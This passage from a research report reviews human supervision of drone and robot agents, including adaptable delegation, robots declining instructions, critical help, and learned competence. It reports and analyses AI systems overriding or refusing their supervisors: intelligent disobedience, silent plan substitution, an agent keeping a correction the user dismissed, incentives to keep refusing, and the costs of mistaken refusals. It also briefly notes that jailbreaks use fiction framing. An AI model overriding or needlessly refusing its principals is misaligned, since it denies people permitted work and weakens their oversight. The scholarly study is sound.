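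Part of the increase in trust may have been deserved. The agent planned equally well in both versions, but the lowest trust rating was 2.0 for version A and 3.9 for version B. An operator who sees only "Planning failed" may blame the planner when the real cause is a closed corridor, and stating the cause prevents this. Version B also gave operators better information, so it was reasonable to trust it more in that respect. The fall in unworkable orders is better evidence than the ratings, because it shows that operators had a more accurate idea of what the drone could do at that moment.

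In the experiment, the agent was always right about its own abilities, so the results can't show whether operators would trust it too much when it was wrong. During a vehicle search in fog, for instance, a well-calibrated operator would doubt the result but still trust the route planning, while an operator who had merely been reassured would believe the result. Version B might make that mistake more likely because it would still list vehicle detection as available. The single questionnaire at the end of each mission could not have distinguished these operators because its questions were about the system in general. None of the nine measures recorded how much the operators chose to delegate, so it is unknown whether the extra trust changed what they handed over.

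### One agent on two aircraft

Because the planner works only with capability entries, it should not need changing for a new aircraft. Clauß's team tested this on Explorer, a fixed-wing drone, and OktoXL, an eight-rotor drone. Explorer made twelve test flights over the university grounds in 2014 and OktoXL made eleven. *Flight testing of agent supervisory control on heterogeneous unmanned aerial system platforms* (Rudnick, Clauss and Schulte, 2014) reports that the architecture worked on both, with the same operator interface and the same style of giving orders.

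The two aircraft differed enough to make this a fair test of the format. Explorer flew at 150 metres and about 17 metres per second, and the agent had to allow for a turning radius of 500 metres. Explorer could send video only from part of the area, and its camera was too poor at that height for software to recognise people or vehicles. OktoXL flew at 15 metres, could turn on the spot and sent video continuously. Neither aircraft could take off or land by itself, so the agent asked a safety pilot to do it.

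These differences changed the agent's plans. When the operator ordered a search for people, Explorer recorded video, carried it to a place with a connection and left the recognition to the operator. OktoXL did the processing during the flight, and its plan had no separate transmission step. For Explorer, the agent's search pattern followed the boundary of the area, while for OktoXL the agent calculated the spacing of the waypoints from the flying height and the camera's usable angle.

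One Explorer flight of about twelve minutes also included two staged failures. Three minutes after take-off, with two of three targets recorded, the experimenter disabled the sensor. The agent reported the loss six seconds later and kept the aircraft circling. Within another nine seconds, the operator ordered it to transmit what it had already recorded. The video showed a person, and the operator sent the drone back for a closer look. Later the experimenter closed the corridor on the drone's route home, and two seconds later the agent had produced a new flight plan without involving the operator.

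For the second look at the person, the operator ordered only reconnaissance, but the agent then flew to the transmission point and sent the video. Clauß attributes this to the agent's knowledge that transmission needs a connection. But that rule only covers how to transmit. It does not explain why the agent decided to transmit, since the planning model counts reconnaissance as complete once the recording is on board. The extra step was useful, but an operator who had read the model would not have predicted it.

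The flights show that the capability format and the planner can be used on different aircraft. Engineers still had to connect each autopilot through its own driver, supply the flight characteristics and establish which functions were available. A portable format does not ensure that the entries are accurate. The team partly specified in advance where Explorer's video link would count as available, and assumed a constant link for OktoXL, so the flights did little to test the agent's predictions about its connection.

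The clearest example is OktoXL's object detection. The agent listed it as a capability, flew the search pattern and added a vehicle and two people to the map. But the recognition software was not yet good enough for real flights, so the "detections" came from positions the team had stored beforehand. This was a legitimate way to test the coordination between operator, agent and aircraft, but the agent was treating object detection as available when it did not yet work on that aircraft.

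## Playbook and guided access: choosing how much to hand over

Clauß's agent let its operator add constraints to an order or reserve a function such as the camera. Rudnick, who later worked on drones at the same university, objected that the operator still could not choose the level at which to step in. Playbook, a delegation method from the United States, and guided access, Rudnick's design, both offer that choice. Both are forms of adaptable automation.

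### Calling a play

An American football team practises its plays, so the players need only a few words from the coach to know what to do and what to expect from each other. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) applied this idea to let one or a few people control several unmanned vehicles. *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) set out the general method.

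Playbook depends on a task model that the supervisor and the automation share. The model is a hierarchy in which each task divides into smaller ones, down to steps that a machine can carry out. As a made-up example, a play called "watch the bridge" might consist of choosing a drone, flying it to the bridge, filming the bridge and returning. The flight would divide again into planning a route and following it.

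Because the supervisor and the automation use the same model, the supervisor can give instructions at any point in the hierarchy. With "watch the bridge," the supervisor delegates the whole play. Adding "stay east of the river" constrains the route and leaves everything else to the automation. A supervisor who wants more control can also name the drone, draw the route and set the camera angle.

This changes what a level of automation means. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a level is a number. Miller's *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* describes such levels as labels, each covering a range of fairly similar relationships between people and machines. Miller and Parasuraman instead treat a level as a pattern of roles and authorisations over tasks. In the bridge play, the drone might choose its route freely, ask before crossing the river and leave the camera to the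 supervisor. A list of who does each task and what needs approval fully describes that arrangement. The list covers only authority, so the automation also needs to know its own capabilities.

Miller and Parasuraman expect flexible delegation to improve situation awareness and overall performance, balance the supervisor's workload and help people use automation more accurately. They illustrate the method with a prototype for planning drone missions and a scenario of its use. A scenario can show how someone would delegate at several levels, but it can't measure the expected benefits.

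A supervisor who calls a whole play also gives up some oversight. Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that delegation can't save people mental effort if they have to know everything the automation is doing and why. What the automation reports should therefore depend on what the supervisor delegated. A supervisor who asked only for pictures of the bridge by noon needs to know that fog will delay them, but has little use for a message about each course change. A supervisor who prescribed the course needs those messages too.

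IMPACT, a later system based on Playbook, lets one operator guard a military base with fifteen vehicles, five each in the air, on the ground and on the water. The plays range from moving one vehicle to directing a swarm, and the operator can adjust the parameters of most of them. Rudnick points out that the operator cannot change the functions inside a play, and also criticises plays for following a script, which leaves the operator to find a better play when the situation changes. The first criticism applies more to IMPACT than to Miller and Parasuraman's method, which is meant to let the supervisor delegate at several levels of the hierarchy.

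### Too little access and too much

Rudnick starts with accidents to argue that people should be able to intervene in the inner workings of automation. In 2016 a Belgian research drone briefly lost radio contact after take-off and switched to an emergency mode. Contact returned, but the operators could not cancel the mode. A second fault, in the autopilot software, kept the drone from heading for its emergency landing point. Nobody on the ground could correct the autopilot, so the drone flew about 110 nautical miles to the south-west, accompanied by Belgian and French interceptors, until it ran out of fuel and crashed in a field in northern France.

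Unchecked access has its own dangers. In 1999 a Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance drone, left the runway while taxiing because someone had mistakenly programmed a taxi speed of 155 knots, or nearly 290 kilometres an hour. Unlike the Belgian drone, whose operators needed a way to override the automation, the Global Hawk needed a check on the speed it was given.

Rudnick uses the term "masking" (*Verdeckung*) for designs in which the system uses a function internally but gives the user no access to it. Early robot vacuum cleaners, for example, stayed out of areas the owner closed off with magnetic strips. Many newer ones map the room and avoid obstacles, but no longer let the owner close off an area. Masking makes a system simpler to use and prevents some mistakes, but it relies on the higher-level automation to use the hidden function correctly in every situation. A cautious designer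 limits a drone to conditions in which it endangers nothing, but an operator may have good reason to exceed those limits. A commander might accept losing a drone for the sake of a mission, but an automatic return function would bring it home when fuel ran low.

When every function is open to the operator, the agent no longer knows what the operator is trying to do. If the operator draws a route by hand, the agent can't tell what the route is for, and it may stop helping or work against the operator. Denk and colleagues had addressed such mismatches by showing the operator the agent's view of the task. Rudnick thought constantly comparing the agent's view with the operator's would be too much work, and that software for inferring people's intentions was not yet reliable enough. Guided access therefore requires the operator to state their intention first.

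### How guided access works

At the start of a mission, the low-level functions are locked. The operator gives the agent a task, such as scouting a road, and the agent makes a hierarchical plan and draws it on the map. The operator can zoom in to see the subtasks and then the flight path. The operator can then change parts of the plan, and the agent handles the rest. Rudnick's operators can therefore see the plan before deciding what to change, whereas Clauß's operators reserved a function before the agent planned.

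The operator can change a setting, such as the altitude, or replace a result, such as the route. Rudnick's version also lets the operator steer the camera and set how carefully the drone must avoid being noticed by its target. This last setting has three levels, from "detection is acceptable" to "avoid detection at any price", and determines how close the drone may fly.

Every change belongs to a task, so the agent can check it against that task's goal. When the operator moves a waypoint, the agent simulates the revised plan and warns of problems such as flying into missile range or crossing an airspace boundary, but the operator may ignore the warning.

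If contact is lost during a manual change, the agent can continue with the operator's version, and it returns to its own plan only if the operator's version makes the task impossible. Rudnick expects guided access to help most during long losses of contact. The tests did not examine this, because Rudnick assumed short radio interruptions and no technical defects.

Guided access works only if the menu contains a task that matches the operator's intention. If it doesn't, the operator has to enter an unsuitable task to unlock the controls, and the agent then helps with the wrong goal. The same happens when the operator selects the wrong task by mistake. Rudnick acknowledges that the design cannot solve this by itself.

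### Four helicopter crews with three drones

Rudnick first tested the system in a simulator with seven active and retired helicopter pilots from the German armed forces. They formed four crews of two, with one pilot serving in two crews. Their average age was 51, and they had about 3,900 flying hours each. After a day and a half of training, each crew flew five transport missions. One pilot flew the helicopter while the other, as commander, handled the usual command duties and also directed three simulated drones that scouted ahead.

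Commanders could use task orders, free access and guided access whenever they liked. The campaign could therefore show how people use such a system but not which kind of access works best. Rudnick also left gaps in the automation on purpose so that commanders would have to step in. For instance, the search path planner did not account for threats or airspace boundaries. In every mission, the crew heard by radio that drones had to pass on a particular side of a certain house because special forces were operating there. The agent did not have this information, so the commander had to redraw the route.

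On average, the helicopter spent 90 per cent of its time in potentially hostile territory flying over ground the drones had already scouted. The drones found every object on the main route, but the simulation counted an object as found as soon as it came into a camera's view. The result therefore shows that the drones looked in the right places, but gives little evidence of whether they could recognise a threat.

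About three-quarters of the commanders' interventions concerned the camera and the rest concerned the flight. In one case, a fault in the automation had left a stretch of the route unscouted as the helicopter approached. There was no time for a normal reconnaissance task, so the commander had a nearby drone's camera scan the gap directly. The most active commander intervened three to four times as often as either of the two least active.

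The agent's warnings worked best where it had the relevant information. It warned of 30 impending violations of airspace boundaries it knew about, and only five occurred. It could not help with the restriction involving the house, which commanders broke in three of the twenty flights, twice because they reacted too late and once because the commander was busy with something else. The agent also gave 42 warnings about enemy threats, and drones entered threatened areas 32 times. These warnings had less effect partly because commanders decided ten times to leave a drone in danger when the mission seemed worth the risk.

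All this took a good deal of the commanders' time. From eye tracking and a log of which aircraft the commander had selected, Rudnick estimates that they spent about 65 per cent of each mission on the drones. That comes to about 10.1 minutes per drone in an average mission of 47 minutes. Each drone spent about 25.8 minutes planning or carrying out tasks. Rudnick puts these figures into a standard formula for the share of attention a robot demands:

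attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + time the robot works unattended)

The result is 10.1 / 35.9, or 0.28, and its inverse gives a theoretical limit of about 3.6 drones per operator. Rudnick multiplies this limit by three, because the commanders had three drones, and concludes that someone without a commander's other duties could direct ten. This looks like a mistake, because the times already apply to a single drone. Ten drones at ten minutes each would need 100 minutes of attention in a 47-minute mission. An operator could perhaps manage ten by intervening less with each, but would then depend much more on the agent's plans.

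### Guided and free access in real flight

Rudnick then compared the kinds of access using a real drone, a small flying wing that one person directed from a van on the university's test grounds. Five officers aged 22 or 23, none with drone experience, each flew ten short missions with each of three versions of the interface: task orders only, free access and guided access. The order of the versions varied. Strong wind forced some missions into the simulator, which left 139 of the planned 150 for analysis.

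Rudnick expected no difference between the versions in ordinary missions and so chose four kinds that the automation handled badly:

- looking into a cave, which was possible only from one direction
- flying very low to deter enemy forces
- reconnoitring near a missile site that was already destroyed but that the system still listed as active
- scouting a target while staying at least 200 metres away, where the automatic route was inadequate

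Free access did best on two of the five performance measures, keeping the cave entrance in view from the right direction for longest and coming slightly closer to the required low altitude. Guided access was second on both. With task orders alone, the drone had the right view of the cave for only 75 per cent as long as with guided access. But operators with free access took clearly longer over the missions near the destroyed missile site and very rarely kept the required distance from the target. Guided access did best at keeping that distance. It was slightly worse than task orders at staying out of enemy range, which Rudnick attributes mainly to the wind.

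The advantage of guided access over free access may come partly from giving operators a good first draft, and not only from the agent's knowledge of the goal. With free access, operators had to draw a route from scratch and tell the agent to follow it, whereas with guided access they could edit a route that the agent had already planned. A version of free access with editable routes would have helped to separate the two effects.

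Finer control again took more time. Across all missions, task orders were the fastest because operators spent less time planning before they sent the drone off. The flights took about as long in all three versions. The average mission lasted only 86 seconds, including planning, so a few extra seconds of planning made a visible difference that would matter less in an hour-long mission.

To measure workload, Rudnick had the operators report the drone's position about twice a minute whenever they had attention to spare. By this measure, workload was lowest with task orders and highest with free access. In a questionnaire, though, operators tended to rate guided access as the least demanding. Four of the five ranked it first for real missions, while the fifth preferred free access as more flexible, and all five ranked task orders last. Rudnick describes the advantages of guided access as a trend,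 and a sample of five can't support a stronger claim. Rudnick also picked the missions to expose the weaknesses of task orders, so the results can't show how often finer control would be worth the extra effort in everyday use.

### What finer control costs

How much time supervision takes depends largely on whether the supervisor knows when to step in. In an invented example, inspecting a route takes 10 seconds, correcting it takes another 30, and one route in ten needs correcting. A supervisor who inspects all ten routes and corrects the bad one spends 130 seconds. If the agent reliably flags the bad route, a supervisor who inspects only flagged routes spends 40. If the agent flags only half of the bad routes, that supervisor spends even less time, but one route in twenty goes ahead with an unnoticed fault.

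An agent that knows its own limits therefore makes coarse delegation safer and fine control easier. Guided access improves the agent's knowledge of the operator's goal, but not of its own limits or of the world, so the agent still would not have known about the special forces in the house. At the destroyed missile site, only the operator had the right information, and a system that strictly enforced its checks would have kept the drone away from a harmless place. This is a good reason to let operators overrule warnings, although they may then overrule correct ones too.

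People can sometimes get finer control even when it is withheld. In the missions with a minimum distance, some operators who had only task orders got round the restriction by pausing the task, which made the drone circle and stopped the camera. Halfway round they resumed the task, so the drone finished the circle while the camera moved on along the road. By repeating this, they scouted the whole road without flying too close, though from further away and with poorer pictures. Rudnick notes that this would have failed if the threat had been in the middle of the route.

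## Robots that decline instructions, and what refusal costs

Rudnick's agent warned commanders about a dangerous route but flew it if they insisted. Some robots can decline instead. A refusal may prevent damage that the person did not foresee, but it also overrules the person, and the robot may be wrong.

### Conditions for accepting an instruction

People turn down requests for many reasons, from inability to moral objections. Briggs and Scheutz (2015) wanted a robot that could do the same and explain why. Their paper, *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, sets out five conditions that should hold before a robot accepts an instruction. The last column of the table relates these conditions to the distinction between ability and authority.

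| Condition | Question for the robot | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Do I know how to do it? | Ability |
| Capacity | Am I physically able to do it, now and normally? | Ability |
| Priority and timing | Can I do it right now? | Ability, given the robot's other tasks |
| Social role | Does my role oblige me to do it? | The authority of the person giving the order |
| Permissibility | Would it violate a norm? | Limits on the robot's own authority |

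Priority is a mixed case. A busy robot may be able to drop its current job, so whether it should accept a new one also depends on how someone has ranked the two.

Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, expect little dispute about refusals for lack of knowledge, capacity or time. They defend the other two grounds by imagining robots that cannot refuse on them. One robot follows a stranger who asks it to come along. A contractor tells another to fetch one more plank, and it rips a board off the neighbour's fence. Both robots can do what they were told, so knowing their own abilities better would not stop them.

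Briggs and Scheutz programmed a first version of the checks into a Nao, a small humanoid robot. Its central rule for an instruction X is:

adopt X as a goal if obligated(X) and not permitted(not X)

The robot takes on a task if its role obliges it to and no rule allows it to leave the task undone. A superior's order creates that obligation, though some goals need an administrator's order. The robot may decline any task that might harm someone, including itself. *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"*, a Scientific American article for general readers, also lists needless damage to the robot under norms.

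In the demonstration, the robot stood on a table. It sat down and stood up on command. When the person told it to walk forward, it had no information about any danger, so it adopted the goal. The walking routine switched on the sonar, which detected no surface ahead, and the routine failed. The robot replied that it could not walk forward because there was "no support ahead", and it stored that fact.

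The person repeated the order. This time the robot did not start the routine, because its rules now implied that walking might harm it and that it could therefore decline. It answered, "But, it is unsafe." The person said, "I will catch you." The rule about edges allows exceptions, and the promise counted as one, so the robot walked when the person gave the order again.

The missing surface caused both refusals, but the first sounded like an inability. Briggs and Scheutz stress that the robot was capable of taking the step, so a person who took "cannot" literally might have looked for a fault in its legs. The stated reason was more useful than the word "cannot", because someone who knows that the edge is the problem can offer to stand there, just as Clauß's operators could repair a plan once they knew why it had failed.

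The robot's acceptance is less impressive than its refusals, because its rules do not check whether the person intends to catch it or is close enough to do so. Briggs and Scheutz also don't explain why the sonar check stopped the first attempt but not the last. They present the dialogue as a proof of concept, and they hand-coded the logic that picks an explanation.

### Less than the order, more, or something else

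An agent that accepts an order may still do something other than what the person asked. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, classify help by comparing it with the task the person delegated. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2000), in *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, also include help that falls short of the task. Suppose that someone asks a drone to photograph the north side of a bridge:

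- **Sub help** achieves part of the task. The drone photographs half of the north side.
- **Literal help** is exactly what the person asked for.
- **Overhelp** goes further without changing the person's plan. The drone photographs the south side too.
- **Critical help** produces the result in a different way. The drone sends a suitable picture that another drone took an hour ago.
- **Hyper-critical help** serves an interest that the person had not considered and leaves the task undone. The drone sees a boat sinking and circles above it.

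An agent can also change the plan while doing less or more than the task, which gives critical sub help and critical overhelp.

Refusal is not on the list of kinds of help, because an agent that refuses gives none. But refusal has an advantage over the more inventive kinds of help, because the person knows the task is still undone. An agent that silently substitutes its own plan may leave the person believing that the original one is under way. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that such a change can upset a larger plan involving other agents. The agent may also be wrong about what its action will achieve, or its role may not entitle it to make the change. They see a general trade-off, since a more intelligent and autonomous delegate also obeys less quickly and passively.

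In *Redefining User Expectations* (2023), Cantucci, Falcone and a colleague tested critical help on 84 visitors to an exhibition centre in Rome. A Nao robot asked each visitor for their favourite period of art, then offered them two virtual tours. The literal tour kept to that period. The critical tour could include important works from other periods, chosen by weighing their importance against how crowded the simulated rooms were.

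Visitors were more satisfied with the critical tour but less satisfied with the robot's choice, given their stated tastes. The gain was statistically significant only among those who saw the critical tour first, although the paper's discussion describes it as independent of order. The drop in satisfaction with the robot's choice did not depend on order. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that people dislike a robot departing from their request than that they like the result.

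The stakes were also low, and a bad guess wasted only a few minutes of a visitor's time. *Autonomous Critical Help provided by an Artificial Agent*, by Cantucci and Falcone, describes an earlier pilot with 26 people, fifteen of whom got a tour that differed from their stated preference. Four of the fifteen gave the recommendation the lowest possible rating, including one who had asked for Cubism and got Expressionism.

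### A formal case for and against obedience

The museum robot departed from the request because it had inferred what the visitor would like. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, examine mathematically when a robot should act on such inferences. In each round of their model, the robot can choose among several actions. Every action *a* has measurable features φ(*a*), such as time and noise, and the person gives each feature a weight. With θ standing for the weights, the value of an action is

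R(*a*) = θ · φ(*a*)

The person knows θ but the robot does not. The person usually orders a good action, and the probability of ordering *a* is proportional to exp(R(*a*)/β). If β is close to zero, the person almost always orders the best action, and if β is very large, the orders are almost random. The robot cannot ask questions. It estimates θ from the orders so far and takes the action that scores highest on that estimate, even if the person ordered a different one.

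Two quantities describe the robot's behaviour. Obedience, O, is the probability that it follows the order. The autonomy advantage, Δ, is the average amount it gains by using its own judgement:

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

A robot that always obeys has O = 1 and Δ = 0, so a robot can improve on the person's orders only by sometimes disobeying. If its model of the person is correct, the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one. The best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. As it receives more orders, it learns θ and eventually follows an order only when it is the best choice. Erratic people have the most to gain from such a robot, but it learns more slowly from them because their orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

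These results depend on the robot knowing which features matter to the person. Suppose a delivery robot can take a route of 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and the person orders the 20-minute route because it is the quietest. The robot's model includes time but not noise. Under that model, someone who wants a fast delivery should choose 10 minutes, and someone who wants a slow one should choose 30. No weight on time makes 20 minutes the single best choice, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and takes another route, even if the person repeats the order every day.

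In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that did not consider all the relevant features disobeyed too often, and their Δ could fall below zero, meaning their owners would have been better off with blind obedience. Robots that also considered irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be but still gained from autonomy. Their extra obedience makes sense, because a robot that considers more features can find more reasons why an order might be right.

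Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is faulty. One common estimation method picks the weights that make the orders so far most probable. A robot that uses this method with a complete model should agree with nearly any first order it receives. The robot therefore obeys every order for a trial period, ten orders in the simulations, and calculates what proportion of them it would have followed if each had been its first. If it would often have disobeyed, its model probably lacks something and it should keep obeying. In the simulations this raised Δ for robots with missing features and did not lower it for the others in the long run. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err towards obedience until then.

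Their argument applies more to critical help than to refusal. In the model, a robot disobeys by silently doing something else, and its only advantage is a better idea of what the person wants. The robot on the table had a sonar reading instead, so it could have been right about the edge even if it was quite wrong about what the person wanted.

### Guide dogs and intelligent disobedience

A guide dog that sees a car coming will refuse its handler's order to go forward into the road. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) uses the dog as a model for artificial teammates and argues that strict obedience limits what they can contribute.

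Mirsky's agent, based on earlier work with Peter Stone, has standing goals such as the handler's safety. It infers the handler's current goal and plan, then checks the plan for conflicts with its standing goals. If it finds one, it can suggest another plan, ask a question or, if necessary, override the order. Checking the plan lets the agent look further ahead than checking a single instruction would. A guide robot might find the next turn safe but recognise that the route leads to a crossing the handler cannot manage, and propose a different route straight away.

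Mirsky discusses several objections to letting agents disobey. People already trick language models into ignoring safety rules by presenting harmful requests as fiction, and an attacker could exploit an agent's capacity to disobey in the same way, so that capacity would need safeguards. Responsibility is also harder to assign when an override goes wrong. And people may lose trust in an agent whose override runs against their intuitions, even when the outcome is good. Mirsky would therefore begin with fully cooperative settings and clearly defined limits, with human designers keeping ultimate control. Mirsky also proposes assuming at first that the agent's objectives match those of its human teammates. That assumption does not solve the problem Milli and colleagues identified, because their robot already shares the person's aims and still gets the person's wishes wrong when its model of them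 leaves out relevant features.

The guide dog example is too narrow to support some of Mirsky's other examples of intelligent disobedience. The dog can see something that its handler cannot, and when it refuses, the pair usually just stand still on the pavement. Mirsky also includes a grammar checker that corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction. In that case, the user can see the text and may know that the odd wording is deliberate, but still ends up with an altered document.

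Standing still can also be a problem. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a guide dog's handler as a leader who proposes actions and the dog as a follower who obeys or blocks them. The leader knows only which actions reach the goal, while the follower also knows which are harmful. The leader scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm. The follower scores 1 for blocking a harmful action and −1 for blocking a harmless one. If both play as well as possible, they reach the goal whenever a safe way exists.

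If the leader and follower have no safe way to reach the goal, they are in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap. A traffic island would be one if the traffic never stopped, because the leader could never leave it without harm. The follower keeps the leader safe there forever and scores a point each time it blocks a harmful order, so it scores more by entering a trap than by reaching the goal. The leader can prevent this by insisting on actions that reach the goal, since the follower loses points for blocking them. Even so, rewarding an agent for correct refusals gives it an incentive to stay where harmful orders keep coming.

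In this game, the surroundings never change and the follower always recognises harm correctly. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real systems make mistakes. They worry about a follower that obeys a harmful order, but a real agent will also refuse orders it should have carried out.

### When half the refusals are mistaken

An agent can judge fairly accurately which orders it can carry out and still be wrong in most of its refusals. In an invented example, a supervisor gives an agent 2,000 orders, of which 100 are beyond it. The agent correctly refuses 90 of these, but it also wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the other 1,900, which is 95 orders. So 95 of its 185 refusals, or 51 per cent, are mistaken.

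The check is still informative, because it cuts the failure rate among tasks the agent attempts from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent (10 of 1,815 accepted orders). The supervisor should trust the agent's acceptances far more than its refusals. A single level of trust would be too low for the acceptances or too high for the refusals.

The share of refusals that are mistaken depends heavily on how often the supervisor gives orders the agent cannot carry out. If 500 of the 2,000 orders were impossible, the same check would correctly refuse 450 of them and mistakenly refuse 75 possible ones, so only 14 per cent of refusals would be wrong. If a menu like Clauß's removed most of the impossible orders beforehand and left only 20 among the 2,000, the check would correctly refuse 18 and mistakenly refuse 99, so 85 per cent of refusals would be wrong. A supervisor with an accurate mental model of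 the agent will therefore find its refusals less reliable, because fewer of that supervisor's orders are impossible.

Whether the refusals are worthwhile depends on the stakes. In the illustration at the start of this report, a success was worth 10, a failure −40, and doing the task personally 2. If the agent always succeeds at tasks within its ability, each correct refusal gains 42 and each mistaken one loses 8. The table compares three policies with accepting every order, first with these values and then with a failure worth only −4. It assumes that each question to the supervisor subtracts 1.

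| Policy when the check objects | Gain if a failure costs 40 | Gain if a failure costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 3,020 | −220 |
| Ask, and the supervisor always answers correctly | 3,595 | 355 |
| Ask, and the supervisor always insists | −185 | −185 |

An agent should refuse a task when failure would have serious consequences, even though half of its refusals are mistaken, and try the task when the consequences would be minor. In both cases, asking first is better than refusing if the supervisor answers well, because a mistaken objection then takes up a moment of the supervisor's attention instead of leaving the task undone.

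A supervisor who has seen many mistaken objections may stop considering them and insist every time, including the 90 times when the agent is right. With the severe failures, refusing becomes a better policy than asking well before that point, once the supervisor wrongly overrules 14 of the 90 correct objections. The supervisor therefore needs a way to tell good objections from bad ones. A person can check "No support ahead" by looking, but can't do the same with a bare "I cannot do that".

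People may also give way when they shouldn't. Briggs and colleagues describe experiments in which participants told a robot to knock down towers of soda cans. The robot, controlled by a hidden experimenter, protested when told to knock down a red tower it had apparently just built. It would have complied after three repeated requests. Between a third and a half of participants ended the task before then. That is encouraging if the robot has a good reason to object, but people who give way to a mistaken refusal may never find out that it was mistaken.

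There is little direct evidence on how mistaken refusals affect trust. In *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025), 54 people read about robots that received risky orders, such as lifting a crate above the robot's rated capacity. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust in robots that complied at 2.8 on average, and in robots that refused at 6.1 or 6.2, depending on how the robot phrased the refusal. But all ten orders were clearly dangerous, so every refusal was correct.

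Kuzmenko and Shvai used these ratings to build a simulation in which robots learn when to refuse. Its formula for trust rewards safe outcomes and explanations and penalises accidents, but it does not penalise mistaken refusals. One trained robot refused about 19 times per episode, and 78 per cent of its refusals were justified. A simpler robot, which refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold, refused about 11 times, and 91 per cent of its refusals were justified. Simulated trust was 0.98 out of 1 for the trained robot and 0.26 for the simpler one. Some of that gap was warranted because the trained robot caused far fewer accidents, but the simulation could not show how its extra mistaken refusals would affect a real supervisor's trust.

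The simulation does support giving robots options besides obeying and refusing. The robots could ask for clarification, which reduced their uncertainty about the risk, or propose a safer alternative. When Kuzmenko and Shvai removed both options, the share of risky orders that ended in an accident rose from 1.7 to 5.0 per cent, and the robots became much worse at judging when to refuse.

Asking questions has drawbacks too. Mirsky notes that people can find frequent questions intrusive, especially at inconvenient moments. Briggs and colleagues cite evidence that a clarifying question about an improper order can have a bad influence on the person who gave it and on bystanders. They suspect this happens when the robot seems willing to comply. In their own experiment, 58 people watched videos of a robot responding to improper requests. Viewers tended to find the reply "Are you sure that you should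 be asking me" too mild when someone asked the robot to look for money in another person's wallet. They found a moral rebuke much too harsh when the request was for a hint in a board game, and they liked the robot less for it.

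## Robots that estimate their own competence

Briggs and Scheutz specified in advance the grounds on which their robot would refuse an order. A robot might instead work out from evidence when it needs a person's help. Some researchers have robots learn this from how people respond to the robots' actions. Others have the robot simulate a task beforehand and report how well the simulated attempts went.

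### Learning from approval and override

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe a robot that learns from people's responses. They developed the idea further in a journal article, *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022). The robot's planner combines three models:

- The domain model describes the task: the possible situations, the robot's actions, the probability of each result and the costs. The robot looks for the cheapest way to its goal, on average.
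- The autonomy model lists the levels of autonomy at which the robot can act. Its "autonomy profile" states which levels the robot may use for each action in each situation. A profile might rule out unsupervised driving in a school zone, for instance.
- The feedback model estimates how likely a person is to approve, reject or override an action, and what the person's help costs.

Most of the work uses four levels.

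| Level | What happens | Responses the robot can learn from |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | A person carries out the action | None |
| 1. Verified | The robot asks for approval first | Approval or disapproval |
| 2. Supervised | The robot acts while a person watches | Override or no override |
| 3. Unsupervised | The robot acts alone | None |

A plan specifies both an action and a level of autonomy for every situation. "Cross the road, but ask first" and "cross the road alone" are separate options with separate expected costs. The planner may therefore choose a longer route to avoid a crossing where the robot would need help.

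Basich and colleagues define the robot's competence for action *a* in situation *s* as

competence(*s*, *a*) = the level *l* with the lowest *q*(*s*, *a*, *l*)

Here *q* is the expected total cost of taking the action at level *l* and then continuing as well as possible, given the person's true response probabilities. Competence in this sense is a recommended amount of help, not a success rate. It depends on both the robot and the person, so a robot with a nervous supervisor can have a lower competence than an identical robot with a relaxed one.

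The robot doesn't know the true response probabilities at first, so it estimates them and revises the estimates after each response. It can learn about an unused level only by trying it. It picks a neighbouring level at random, favouring those with lower expected cost, and asks the person's permission before adding a new level to its profile. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration. If the first profile contains only levels the person would allow, the robot will never work at a level the person would forbid.

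They also prove that, as responses accumulate without limit, the robot ends up working at its competence in every situation. The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The person's responses follow fixed probabilities that depend only on the current situation, action and level, and the person answers the same request in the same way apart from occasional errors.
- Every combination of situation and action keeps recurring.
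- The robot can reach the best level from its starting level in steps that the person would allow.

The theorem does not specify how many responses are enough. It also guarantees only the best level of autonomy for this robot with this person, which may be no autonomy.

### A door the robot has seldom opened

Suppose that a delivery robot meets an unfamiliar type of door. The costs in this example come from a driving simulation in the journal article, and the rest is invented. A person's help costs 10 if the person does the job, 2 if the robot asks for approval and 1 if the person supervises. Disapproval adds a penalty of 3, and the person then has to open the door, for another 10. An override adds 10. With *p* for the probability of approval and *r* for the probability of an override, the expected costs are

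ask first: 2 + 13(1 − *p*)
work under supervision: 1 + 10*r*

To estimate the probability of each response at a given level, the robot adds one imaginary response of each kind to its record. It therefore starts by treating both responses as equally likely, and after eight approvals out of eight it estimates the probability of approval as 9/10.

| Experience with this door | Person opens it | Robot asks first | Robot is supervised |
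|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8.5 | 6 (not yet allowed) |
| Eight approvals | 10 | 3.3 | 6 (not yet allowed) |
| Then eight supervised openings, no override | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |
| Eight disapprovals instead | 10 | 13.7 | 6 (not allowed) |

At first the robot may only ask or hand over, and asking is the better option. After eight approvals, asking also looks better than supervision, but the figure of 6 for supervision is still the starting guess. A robot that always chose the option that looked best would never find out that the guess was wrong. The basic exploration rule in the journal article gives the robot about a 6 per cent chance of proposing supervision each time it considers a change.

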